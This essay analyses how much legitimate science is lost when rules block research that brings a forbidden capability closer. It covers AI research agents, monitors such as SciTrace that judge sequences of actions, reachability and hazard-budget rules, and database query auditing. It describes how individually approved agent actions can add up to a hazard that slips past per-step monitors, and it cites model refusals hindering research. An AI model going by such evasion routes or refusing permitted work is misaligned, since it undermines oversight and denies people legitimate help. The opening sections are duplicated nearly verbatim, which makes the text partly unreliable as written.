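# How much legitimate science is lost when rules forbid accumulating dangerous knowledge

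## What is a cumulative knowledge constraint, and how can it block legitimate science?

A cumulative knowledge constraint is a rule that blocks a new research result if, combined with everything already learned, it would come too close to a forbidden capability. A forbidden capability is something the rule is meant to keep from ever becoming possible, such as making a pandemic weapon. The constraint could apply to any organised research, but it matters more now that AI systems carry out research themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses the name "AI Scientist" for a machine that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its theories with some degree of autonomy. Such a machine can accumulate a lot of knowledge quickly, and its developer may want to limit what that knowledge makes possible in total.

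A cumulative knowledge constraint can also block legitimate research, because much basic knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses. A rule that stops a research system from developing a weapon may also stop it from developing a drug. Collateral blocking is the loss of beneficial research that nobody would have misused.

### Why checking each step can fail

The usual way to control dangerous research is stepwise screening, in which a reviewer judges each research step without regard to what is already known. This method can miss knowledge that emerges only when several results are combined. King gives a harmless example from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson connected separate bodies of literature on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes, and hypothesized that fish oil might help patients. The hypothesis was implicit in papers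 already in print, but no publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome directly, so a reviewer who checked those papers one by one would not have found it.

If the papers together imply how to make a weapon, screening each step separately can approve every step and still miss the danger. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for AI research agents that tries to prevent this by assessing their actions as a sequence. In one test task, an agent had to study how a disease-causing bacterium resists antibiotics, with the stated aim of designing new therapies. The agent looked up genetic data, searched a database of resistance genes and requested a protein structure prediction. An older monitor, which checked each action alone, approved all three. SciTrace rated the combination as potentially useful for engineering resistance as well as treating it, and intervened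 at the third action.

Across the whole test, the older monitor approved every action in 80 tasks that a language model judge rated unsafe after seeing the full sequence. SciTrace flagged 63 of the 80. The judge was less reliable in some fields than in others, so the exact share deserves little weight, but the tasks show that individually acceptable actions can add up to something a reviewer would want to stop.

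SciTrace keeps a running record of risk during a single research task. A full cumulative constraint would keep such a record across projects and years. The simplest version of this constraint is a hazard-proximity rule, which blocks any result within a set number of steps of a forbidden capability.

Governments have argued for decades over a similar rule for classifying secrets. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that warrants secrecy and that no single item reveals. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, thought most such decisions were mistaken. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), he pointed out that if the separate items are open, an adversary can collect them too, so classifying the compilation protects very little. He preferred the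 "keystone" principle, under which officials withhold at least one key piece so that the open pieces can never complete the picture. That approach hinders science little if only weapon designers need the withheld piece, but far more if much of medicine needs it.

*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for AI answers to scientific questions, departs from Quist's view that the effort of compiling public facts cannot justify secrecy. Its graders assess how easily a reader could find each fact in public sources and, separately, how hard it would be to integrate the scattered facts into the form the answer gives them. An answer made up entirely of public facts can still receive a high risk rating if the model is the first to assemble them into a workable harmful procedure. I think Quist, a Cold War official, had in mind foreign intelligence services, which can do their own compiling, while the benchmark's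 designers had in mind lone amateurs, who may be unable to.

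## What is a cumulative knowledge constraint, and how can it block legitimate science?

A cumulative knowledge constraint is a rule that judges a new research result together with everything already learned, and blocks the result if the total would come too near a forbidden capability. A forbidden capability is one that the rule says must never become possible, such as making a pandemic weapon. The constraint could apply to any organised research, but it matters more now that AI systems carry out research themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses "AI Scientist" for a machine that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its theories with some degree of autonomy. Such a machine can accumulate a lot of knowledge quickly, and its developer may want to limit what that knowledge makes possible when combined.

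Much basic knowledge has both good and bad uses, so a cumulative knowledge constraint that stops a research system from developing a weapon may also stop it from developing a drug. Collateral blocking is the loss of beneficial research that nobody would have misused.

### Why checking each step can fail

The usual way to control dangerous research is stepwise screening, in which a reviewer judges each research step without regard to what is already known. This method can miss knowledge that several results supply together but none contains alone. King gives a harmless example from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson connected separate literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes, and hypothesized that fish oil might help patients. The hypothesis was implicit in papers already published, but none of them linked fish oil to the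 syndrome directly, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would not have found it.

If a set of papers together implies a weapon, a safeguard that screens each research step separately can approve every step and still miss it. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for AI research agents that tries to prevent this. In one test task, an agent had to study how a disease-causing bacterium resists antibiotics, with the stated aim of designing new therapies. The agent looked up genetic data, searched a database of resistance genes and requested a prediction of a protein's structure. An older monitor that checked each action alone approved all three. SciTrace assessed the actions as a sequence, rated the combination as useful for engineering resistance as well as for treating it, and intervened at the third action.

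Across the whole test, the older monitor approved every action in 80 tasks that a language model judge rated unsafe after looking at the full sequence. SciTrace flagged 63 of the 80. The judge seemed less reliable in some fields than in others, so the exact share deserves little weight, but the older monitor clearly missed dangers that emerge over a sequence of actions.

SciTrace keeps a running record of risk during a single research task. A full cumulative constraint would extend that record across projects and years. The simplest version is a hazard-proximity rule, which blocks any result within a set number of steps of a forbidden capability. How much the rule blocks depends on its formal details.

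Governments have argued for decades over a similar rule for classified information. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional connection that warrants secrecy and that no single item reveals. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, had argued against this practice in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991). He reasoned that an adversary can also collect the open items, so classifying the compilation protects little unless the compiler has added something substantive. He preferred the "keystone" principle, under which officials withhold at least one key piece so that the open pieces can never reveal the whole. The harm to science from that approach depends on whether the withheld piece is something only weapon designers need or something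 much of medicine needs.

Quist held that the effort of compiling public facts could never justify secrecy by itself. *SciHazard* (2026), a recent benchmark for AI answers to scientific questions, does count that effort towards risk. It grades how easily a reader could find each fact in public sources and, separately, how hard it would be to integrate the scattered facts into the form the answer gives them. An answer made up entirely of public facts can therefore still receive a high risk rating if the model is the first to assemble them into a workable harmful procedure. Quist's position fits an adversary such as a foreign intelligence service, which can do its own compiling, while the benchmark's fits a lone amateur, who may be unable to.

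### One piece of knowledge, many uses

The dose of a medicine is an everyday example of what a cumulative constraint puts at risk. Warmbrod (2023) points out in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* that the information that lets a doctor work out the ideal dose for a patient also lets someone work out a lethal one. Doctors, pharmacists, regulators who set safe limits, and hospital staff who treat overdoses all need to know how a drug's effects change as the dose rises. If the forbidden capability is reliable poisoning, that knowledge is one step away from it, and a rule against coming that close would block the knowledge for everyone.

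Researchers call such work dual-use because its results can be used for both good and harm. Warmbrod gives two more examples. Better ways to deliver a gene therapy to the right cells also improve the delivery of a biological agent. Metallurgy was a foundation for nuclear weapons, though the people who studied metals had little reason to suspect it.

The research that a cumulative constraint should cover is very hard to define. In 2007 a US advisory board on biosecurity defined dual-use research as legitimate life-science work that could yield information open to misuse, and Warmbrod remarks that almost all scientific research could meet that definition. The board therefore added a narrower category, research "of concern", for work whose results someone could *directly* misapply. A cumulative constraint cannot be narrowed in the same way, because it is meant to catch indirect contributions.

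### The four outcomes of a screen

Any screen, stepwise or cumulative, can err by missing a hazardous item or by blocking a harmless one. Its detection rate is the share of hazardous items it blocks, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Most screens estimate how hazardous an item is and block everything above some threshold, so lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

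Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, supply a worked case. BioFirewall is a screen for plans to edit human genomes, and as part of the project its developers tested a classifier that separates safe stand-ins for toxins from benign proteins. Their reported rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 482 toxin stand-ins | 347 | 135 |
| 362 benign proteins | 4 | 358 |

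The detection rate is 72 percent and the false-positive rate is 1.1 percent. Both figures are imprecise. The false-positive rate is based on four proteins, and the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 43 to 89 percent.

More than half of the items in that test were hazardous by design. In ordinary research the base rate, meaning the share of all screened items that are hazardous, is surely far lower, so a larger share of the items the same classifier blocked would be harmless. At a hypothetical base rate of one in a thousand, 100,000 items would include 100 hazardous ones. The classifier would catch 72 of them and block about 1,100 harmless items, or about fifteen for every hazard it stopped.

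### Error blocks and rule blocks

Engineers can reduce that kind of loss by building a better classifier. A cumulative constraint also causes a loss that no classifier can reduce.

An error block stops work that the rule, correctly applied, would have allowed, such as a study of soil bacteria that a classifier misclassified as a pathogen. A rule block stops benign work that the rule, correctly applied, does forbid, because the work is a step towards the forbidden capability. Blocking the dose curve under a rule against getting closer to the means of poisoning is a rule block. The classifier made no mistake, since the curve does bring poisoning closer.

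In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) argued that a rule is a generalisation that people follow even where it fits its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign shuts out a well-behaved guide dog. Better eyesight would stop a doorman from mistaking a fur coat for a dog, but he would still turn away the guide dog, because the rule covers it.

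As an invented example, suppose that 60 out of 1,000 research projects lie close enough to a forbidden capability for the rule to cover them, and that only 2 of the 60 would ever have led to misuse. A perfect classifier stops all 60, and 58 of those are rule blocks. An imperfect classifier that also stops 2 percent of the other 940 adds about 19 error blocks. Years of technical work might eliminate the error blocks, but the 58 rule blocks will remain until somebody changes the rule.

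The distinction also affects how to read published error rates. Testers have to label some items as hazardous before they can measure anything, and if the labels follow the rule, every rule block counts as a successful detection. In SciTrace's antibiotic-resistance task, for example, the system scored the request itself as harmless and intervened only because of the combination of actions, and the intervention counted as a catch. If the agent's stated purpose was its real one, that catch was also a rule block on therapeutic research. A screen can therefore have a false-positive rate near zero and still cause heavy collateral blocking.

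A reviewer could look past the rule to its purpose, as a restaurant that bans dogs might still admit a guide dog. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. The rule becomes a rule of thumb, and the reviewer aims for the best result in each case. This would allow many good projects, but it would also bring back the original problem, because a reviewer who weighs each project on its merits can find every step worth taking until the steps add up to the weapon. Schauer describes a middle position in which the reviewer still decides case by case but gives weight to the value of having a rule. A cumulative constraint could work that way, with exceptions for research of unusual benefit. The number of good projects it still blocked would then depend on how readily reviewers granted exceptions and on the range of subjects and outcomes the rule covered.

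### Work delayed, weakened or never done

The damage from a block depends on what happens next, and the mildest loss is usually delay. BioFirewall can flag a plan for human review, and under its access rules a flagged plan from an unverified user stays on hold. The research may go ahead unchanged after review, but a long wait can outlast a grant or an epidemic.

In other cases the work continues with a worse method or a weaker tool. In the antibiotic-resistance task, SciTrace redirected the agent to a harmless laboratory strain while keeping the resistance genes of interest. Much of the biology may carry over, but a new drug has to work against the dangerous bacterium, and its harmless relative may lack some of the features that matter. Swaminathan and colleagues report that the quality of the agents' scientific output held up under their safeguard, but their quality scores do not measure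 whether a finding made in the substitute holds for the original.

The greatest loss is research that is never done. A refusal by BioFirewall is final within that system, whatever the user's credentials. This loss is also the hardest to count, because scientists who expect a refusal may never submit a proposal, leaving nothing in the logs. However, a project that one system refuses may go ahead in another laboratory. Counting refusals then overstates the loss to science, and the public gains less protection, for the reason Quist gave about open information.

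### Who might apply the rule

An AI research system could apply a cumulative constraint to itself, as SciTrace does when the model that runs the research also assesses its risk. The system's developer could also impose one. Developers already make their models refuse some requests, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) describes this as a real hindrance to legitimate research. A funder could decline to pay for projects that come too close to a forbidden capability, and a state could write the constraint into law.

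In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose a mixture of these. An independent AI overseer would check what a research agent sends to an automated laboratory. If it predicted serious danger, the order would stop and human reviewers would be brought in. For sensitive fields, they suggest that governments and institutions allow only trusted researchers access, on monitored systems.

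What the rule can cover depends on who applies it. An AI system can log everything it has learned but may have little information about unpublished work elsewhere. A funder sees proposals, usually before there are results to judge. A state can draw on many laboratories at once, but states have tended to limit their own reach. For example, the same executive order that permits classifying compilations forbids classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security". A cumulative constraint on a research AI would have no such exemption unless its designers wrote one in.

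No known study has measured how much legitimate science is lost under a full cumulative constraint on a research AI, so the evidence comes from partial analogues. Secrecy rules restrict the release of information more than its discovery. SciTrace judges sequences of research actions, but its developers tested it on high-risk tasks, which cannot show how often it would interrupt ordinary science. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but 280 of them were copies of one template with different gene names. Ali and colleagues calculate that the true refusal rate could be as high as 1 percent if all 288 plans count as independent evidence, and as high as 63 percent if only the three underlying templates do.

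## When does a rule against nearing a forbidden capability forbid almost everything?

A better classifier cannot reduce the number of blocks that the rule itself requires. That number depends on how the rule defines "too near" a forbidden capability. We can compare definitions exactly in a small model.

### Knowledge as a growing set of results

Let K be the set of results a research system holds. Some results follow only from a combination of others. "A and B together give C" means that anyone who holds both A and B can derive C, but neither is enough alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses such derivations to model what AI systems can do when they combine capabilities.

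The closure of a set of knowledge K is everything that someone could derive from K. One computes it by adding every result that follows from the current set and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

Spera proves that two sets that are each safe can be unsafe together. Suppose one laboratory holds result A, another holds result B, and the two results together give a forbidden capability. Neither laboratory can derive the capability alone, but both can once they pool their results. This could not happen if every derivation needed only one result. Spera found such joint requirements in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several software tools. Software tasks are a weak guide to how often scientific results combine in this way, though Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis is one example.

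In an invented example, a forbidden capability F requires all three of the findings A, B and C. These findings also support ten benefits, such as medicines. Six of the benefits depend on A, three on B and one on C.

### Four definitions of "too near"

The most permissive rule, the endpoint rule, blocks only F. It preserves all ten benefits, but the system may end up holding A, B and C, from which anyone could derive F.

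A, B and C each lie one derivation step from F, so a hazard-proximity rule with a limit of r steps blocks all three even at r = 1 and loses all ten benefits. The rule blocks A even if nobody is close to finding B or C, because their progress doesn't change A's distance from F.

The rule can cover a great many results when r is larger. If every result has three precursors and no two results share one, the rule covers 3 results at r = 1, 12 at r = 2, 39 at r = 3 and 363 at r = 5. With ten precursors each, it covers 1,110 at r = 3. Real results share many precursors, which lowers the count, but a lot of other work also relies on those shared precursors. The practical effect of a given r depends on how far ordinary research lies from applications, which citation data can help to measure.

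A reachability rule depends on what the system already holds. It blocks any result that would leave F m or fewer findings away. Spera calls the number of missing findings the acquisition distance. The published definition needs a small correction, because it lets a researcher acquire F directly and so puts every capability at most one step away. If only findings other than F count, the distance in the example is 3 at the start and falls by one with each of A, B and C.

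With m = 0, the rule blocks whichever of the three findings comes last. With m = 1 it allows only the first, and with m = 2 it allows none. The loss therefore depends on the order of discovery:

| m | Findings allowed | Benefits lost, best order | Average over all orders | Benefits lost, worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the first two | 1 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 1 | the first | 4 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 2 | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |

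At m = 3 the system breaks the rule before it has done any research.

The remaining option is a hazard budget, which gives each result a hazard score and caps the total. It can allow a few hazardous results as long as the total stays under the cap.

### Why the reachability rule tightens over time

In Spera's model, a capability stays available once someone has derived it, just as a research community cannot unlearn a result. Adding to K can therefore shorten the distance to F but never lengthen it. A result that the rule blocks today will stay blocked, and each new finding may cause it to block more. With m = 1, for example, the system may start with any of A, B and C, but once it has found C, it can never have A or B.

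Other people's publications can also make the rule forbid more. Suppose that m = 1, the system holds A, and another laboratory publishes B. F is now one finding away, and the system has broken the rule without doing anything. Taken literally, the rule then forbids every further result, even in astronomy, because any larger body of knowledge is also within one finding of F. A sensible designer would add an exception for research that doesn't bring F any closer.

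Control engineers have studied a similar problem in vehicles and robots. A fast car may be several metres from a wall and already unable to stop. *Human-AI Safety* describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that seem to violate no constraint now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. (*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes to carry the engineers' methods over to generative AI.)

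Engineers describe such states with two sets. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the system will enter a failure state within a given time, whatever its controller does. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) includes a worst-case disturbance in the definition, such as wind on an aircraft. The viability kernel is the largest set of states within which a controller can keep the system safe. With no time limit, the backward reachable tube consists of all the states outside the kernel. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls this set the "unviability kernel".

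*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to compute safe sets and build safety filters from them. A safety filter uses a monitor to check each proposed action and replaces any flagged action with one from a fallback policy that can keep the system safe. The filter guarantees safety only if the system starts inside the safe set, and in the example with m = 3 the system starts outside it.

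Control theory excludes states from which failure is *unavoidable*, while the reachability rule excludes states from which F is *possible*. A research system can always pause, unlike a fast car, which cannot always stop in time. So if nobody else did research, every state in which F is not yet derivable would be viable, and m = 0 would be strict enough.

Stricter settings make sense because outsiders also do research and can therefore act as the disturbance. Suppose they can see the system's results and make up to m findings of their own. From any state within m findings of F, they can reach F even if the system pauses, so those states form the backward reachable tube. On this reading, m is the number of findings that the most worrying outsiders could make unaided.

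Let D be the distance from public knowledge to F. The system can release at most D − m − 1 of the findings on a shortest route to F. This limit falls as m grows, and when m is D − 1 the system can release none of them. If m is D or more, the outsiders can reach F without the system's help, so blocking its research protects nobody.

How much science the rule blocks depends on the number of shortest routes. With a single route of three findings, it blocks at most those three findings. If many alternative routes together pass through most of basic biology, the rule blocks most of basic biology at m = D − 1.

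Applying the rule also takes a lot of computation. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation needed to find the largest safe set grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. A body of knowledge with n possible findings has 2ⁿ possible states, but the designer does not need to examine them all. Spera's algorithm computes one closure in time proportional to the size of the map of derivations. Checking whether any three of 1,000 candidate findings would complete F takes about 166 million closures, which is slow but feasible.

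The map also has to include derivations nobody has discovered yet, which is a harder problem. A cautious designer might add hypothetical derivations, but each one can bring F closer on the map and so block more research.

### The cheapest set to withhold

A designer with a complete map could choose what to withhold instead of leaving it to the order of discovery. In the example, withholding C alone prevents F and loses one benefit, while blocking all the precursors loses ten. This applies Quist's keystone principle and adds the number of benefits lost.

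It works less well as the list of forbidden capabilities grows. Suppose that a fourth finding, D, supports eight further benefits, which makes eighteen in all, and that the rule has to prevent more and more capabilities:

| Forbidden capabilities | Cheapest set to withhold | Benefits lost |
|---|---|---|
| One that needs A, B and C | C | 1 |
| Add one that needs A and B | B | 3 |
| Add one that needs A and C | B and C | 4 |
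| Add one that needs A and D | A | 6 |
| Add one that needs B and D | A and B | 9 |

The withheld set must contain at least one finding from every recipe. Mathematicians call this a hitting set. Spera calls the recipes minimal unsafe sets, meaning sets that yield a forbidden capability but would not if any one member were removed. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that they correspond to the minimal collections of facts from which a logic program can derive a given conclusion, so a designer can borrow methods from database research.

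Checking whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is quick. It takes one closure for the whole set and one more for each member, with that member left out. Spera mistakenly states that this check is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable in the worst case. The difficult tasks are listing all the minimal unsafe sets, since their number can grow exponentially, and finding the minimum-weight hitting set, which is NP-hard.

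The table assumes that the designer can start over each time a capability joins the list. After the third row, the best policy is to release A and withhold B and C. Once the fourth capability is added, withholding A would lose fewer benefits than releasing it, but A is already public. The designer therefore has to withhold B, C and D, which loses twelve benefits instead of six. A policy that loses few benefits under today's list can lose many more when someone thinks of a new danger.

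Even with the best choice of which findings to withhold, almost all the benefit would be lost if enough small combinations of findings gave a forbidden capability. If any two useful findings did so, the system could release only one, so with 100 equally useful findings, 99 percent of the benefit would be lost. Much less is lost when the combinations are large, because withholding any one of the many findings in a combination is enough to block it.

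### A hazard budget and its price

The mathematics of a hazard budget comes from constrained reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn reward while it keeps a separate cost below a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard problem, here with a single cost:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

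Here π is the agent's policy for choosing actions, sₜ is the state at time t, and aₜ is the action taken at that time. The reward r would be the benefit of a research result, the cost c its hazard, and d the total hazard allowed. E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards and costs count for less.

To solve the problem, one can replace the limit d with a penalty on hazard, using the Lagrangian L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where the multiplier λ is zero or more. For a given λ, the agent maximises r − λc, so a result with no effect on later work is worth having only if its benefit exceeds λ times its hazard. An algorithm can find the right λ by trial and error, repeating the update λ ← λ + α(C(π) − d) with a small step size α. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the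 agent is below it.

The final value of λ is roughly the benefit of one more unit of allowance, so it measures how much legitimate work the limit blocks at the margin. If λ is zero, loosening the limit slightly would gain nothing.

Some standard features of these methods, such as discounting, suit knowledge badly. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) track the remaining budget z, which becomes (z − c)/γ after each step, where c is the amount used in that step and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, an agent with 9 units left will have 10 after a step in which it uses none. That might suit a hazard that fades, but a dangerous result remains dangerous. A budget for knowledge should use γ = 1 for the hazard, so that the allowance never recovers.

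A safety constraint that limits average harm can permit an occasional disaster if most runs are safe, which is unacceptable for a pandemic weapon. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint. Some limit the average, and others require the agent to stay within the limit with probability one. The stricter kind is safer, but Wachi and colleagues note that it usually lowers the agent's reward.

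Searching for λ by trial and error is also a problem, because many of the methods that Wachi and colleagues list for cumulative costs are designed to stay within the limit only once training has finished. A research programme happens only once, so a system that exceeded its hazard limit while searching for λ could not take the knowledge back.

Finally, a fixed hazard score for each result ignores combinations. Suppose that every precursor scores one unit and the budget is two. The system then cannot hold A, B and C together, but it also cannot hold three precursors that belong to different recipes and are harmless together. The designer can avoid this by making the score depend on what the system already holds, so that C scores low while A and B are unknown and high once the system holds both. If each result's score is the amount by which it raises the total hazard of K, the budget becomes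 a limit on that total and behaves much like the reachability rule.

### Why the order of discovery matters

Wachi and colleagues set out a lemma, based on earlier work, showing that a limit on total cost is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to whatever remains of the budget. The same result can therefore be acceptable in January but forbidden in June if the agent has used too much of the budget in between.

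Suppose an agent has a hazard allowance of 10 units. It can first develop five minor results, each with a hazard of 2 and a benefit of 1, and later a vaccine method with a hazard of 4 and a benefit of 20. If it accepts everything that fits within its allowance, it takes all five minor results, has no allowance left for the vaccine method, and ends with a benefit of 5. If it had stopped after three minor results, it could have developed the vaccine method too and ended with a benefit of 23.

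Penalizing use of the allowance would help. With the penalty rate λ at 0.6, each minor result has a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 1.2, so the agent rejects them all, then accepts the vaccine method and ends with a benefit of 20. But to set that rate in advance, someone has to foresee the vaccine method and how much benefit it will bring. This is hardest in basic research, whose uses often become clear only much later. Without such forecasts, an agent may use its allowance on whatever is easiest to discover.

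Databases that protect a secret over many answers have a similar difficulty, since an early answer can make a later one unsafe.

### Is it enough to block the last step?

One could object that A, B and C are harmless until someone combines them, so a rule needs to block only that step. The endpoint rule does this and saves all ten benefits.

The usual reply is that outsiders can take the last step. Spera proves that a group of individually safe members is unsafe exactly when their combined knowledge contains a minimal unsafe set. A system that refuses to derive F but publishes A, B and C gives everyone such a set. If it publishes only A and B, a laboratory that already has C can still complete the set.

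The strength of this reply depends on how hard the last step is. In Spera's model the last step takes no effort, because a derivation happens as soon as its ingredients are present. Some real steps are like that, such as calculating a result from known facts. Others require scarce materials, expensive equipment or years of practice. Knowing metallurgy, for instance, does not give anyone enriched uranium. When the last step is that hard, controls on materials can provide much of the protection, and a rule that blocks metallurgy sacrifices a lot of legitimate research for little extra safety.

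The reply also assumes the results are released. A developer could keep A, B and C inside a secure system and release only finished products. This would protect some benefits, but a new medicine is of little use until regulators, manufacturers and doctors know much about how it works. Other scientists also could not build on the hidden results.

The objection therefore holds for only some capabilities. A single value of m would block too much where the last step is hard, or too little where it is easy. A better rule would set m separately for each forbidden capability, according to what outsiders could plausibly do.

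### Can a result be useful for one purpose only?

Instead of simply releasing or withholding a result, a designer might try to release it in a form that serves only the intended purpose. Computer scientists have studied a version of this idea called least-privilege learning. A user has data X, such as a photograph, and wants a service to predict a label Y, such as whether the person in it is smiling. The user sends the service a processed version, Z, which should help predict Y and reveal nothing else.

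Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove a limit on how useful Z can be for predicting Y without leaking other attributes. They measure usefulness by how much Z improves predictions of Y. In one version of the theorem, this is the base-2 logarithm of the accuracy with Z divided by the accuracy of the best guess without it. They measure leakage by how much Z helps an adversary guess any other attribute, beyond what Y itself reveals. Leakage is within γ if no attribute becomes more than 2^γ times easier to guess. (This γ is not the discount factor.) Under the theorem, if leakage is within γ, usefulness cannot exceed γ.

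Suppose a yes-or-no label is equally likely to be either, and Z raises the accuracy of predicting it from 50 to 90 percent, a factor of 1.8. The usefulness of Z is then log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85, and no bound below 1.8 on the adversary's improvement can hold for every attribute. If leakage has to be zero, Z must be constant or pure noise, which makes it useless.

The proof assumes that the data take finitely many values and that every label has a probability above zero for every input. The second assumption is reasonable for subjective labels such as "attractive", but it fails when the data fully determine the label. The user can then send the label alone, which is useful and leaks nothing beyond itself.

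The label itself can reveal something unwelcome. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and do not count it against Z. In their data on faces, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender, so even a service that received only that label could guess gender somewhat better than without it. A drug's dose curve can also reveal something unwelcome.

Stadler and colleagues also tested the trade-off on 13,143 images of faces, with twelve attributes that could each serve as the label or the secret. For every label, at least one other attribute leaked by more than the usefulness of Z. When they trained the models to hide the attribute that leaked most, it leaked less, but each time another leaked by more than the usefulness of Z. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, prove a similar trade-off for language models, where defences that limit how much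 forbidden information leaks inevitably make the answers less useful.

The least-privilege theorem applies to research only by analogy. Its definition of leakage treats every attribute other than the label as a secret, whereas a cumulative constraint forbids only a list of capabilities. The theorem therefore does not imply that a useful result must bring any particular weapon closer, and if the list is short, some results may well be both useful and safe. A rule that forbade every use except the intended one would be much closer to the theorem's conditions, and under that rule the only perfectly safe release may be a useless one.

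## What do databases that guard a secret across many answers show?

Statistical databases pose a smaller version of the same problem. A hospital or census office wants researchers to have totals and averages, but it must keep each person's record secret. Totals that are harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gives the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting one answer from the other shows whether Mr X has the trait.

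The US Census Bureau tested its published tables from 2010 by trying to reconstruct the confidential records behind them. According to Ted's blog post on privacy attacks, *Research highlights*, the Bureau's team could reconstruct more than 97 million records exactly and with certainty.

One defence is query auditing. A program called an auditor compares each new question with all the earlier ones, and refuses to answer if the new answer, combined with past answers, would reveal one person's value. This is a cumulative knowledge constraint whose forbidden capability is knowing that value. Because the secrets are numbers, researchers can calculate how much the constraint blocks.

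### Three salaries

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. Users may ask for the total salary of any group, but nobody may learn any individual's salary. That rules out the three one-person groups and leaves four possible questions.

Each answer is a linear equation in the unknown salaries, as Xiong explains in *Statistical Databases Query Auditing*, a set of course slides. The auditor stores the equations and checks whether any combination of them isolates one person:

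| Totals already answered | New question | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ana + Ben | Answer |
| Ana + Ben | Ana + Carla | Answer |
| Ana + Ben, Ana + Carla | Ben + Carla | Refuse, because it reveals all three salaries |
| Ana + Ben + Carla | Ana + Ben | Refuse, because it reveals Carla's salary |

A user who first asks for the totals of pairs gets two answers, while a user who first asks for the total of all three gets only one. The loss depends on the order of the questions, as it does under the reachability rule for research.

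It also depends on other people's questions. If users might share their answers, the auditor has to treat them all as one person. Someone who asks for the company total on Monday may prevent everyone else from getting any smaller total on Tuesday. Xiong lists this loss of usefulness for legitimate users as an open problem in auditing.

### How many questions before refusals begin?

Refusals start much later in a large database. In the first study of this kind of usefulness, *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found that an auditor of sum questions on a large database needs to refuse few of them.

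Suppose a database holds n salaries, and each question asks for the total of a random group that includes each person with probability one half. To isolate Ana's salary, a user must combine the answers so that everyone else's salary cancels out. This is possible only if the questions, with Ana left out of them, are linearly dependent. The probability that a new random question depends on j earlier ones in this way is at most 2^(j−n+1). Adding these bounds over k questions and then over all n people puts the chance of revealing anyone's salary below n × 2^(k−n+1).

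With 1,000 people and 980 questions, that chance is below 0.2 percent, so the auditor can very probably answer all 980. It can never answer 1,000 independent questions, because the answers would together determine every salary. The number of questions it answers before its first refusal therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the database.

The calculation assumes that users ask at random, know nothing else about the salaries, and do no harm unless they learn an exact figure. A hostile user can provoke a refusal on the second question by asking for the total of all salaries and then the total of all except Ana's.

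Users who keep asking fare much worse. A 1945 theorem by Paul Erdős implies that an auditor protecting all 1,000 salaries can answer at most about 2.5 percent of all possible group totals, however it chooses them. It can reach that limit by dividing the staff into two halves and answering only questions about groups with equal numbers from each half. Raising every salary in one half by a dollar and lowering every salary in the other by the same amount would leave all those answers unchanged, so they cannot reveal anybody's salary.

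If only Ana's salary is secret, the auditor can release half of all possible totals, for example all those that leave her out. Users could then learn the exact salaries of the other 999 people. Most statistics would change little, because an average over 999 people is usually close to the average over 1,000.

### When a refusal reveals the secret

Suppose users may also ask for the highest salary in a group. A user who knows that three people earn $150,000 in total asks for their highest salary. An answer of $60,000 would be harmless, since the user would not know whose salary it was. An answer of $50,000 would reveal that all three people earn $50,000. An auditor that refuses only when the true answer is dangerous would refuse only in that case, so the refusal would also reveal all three salaries.

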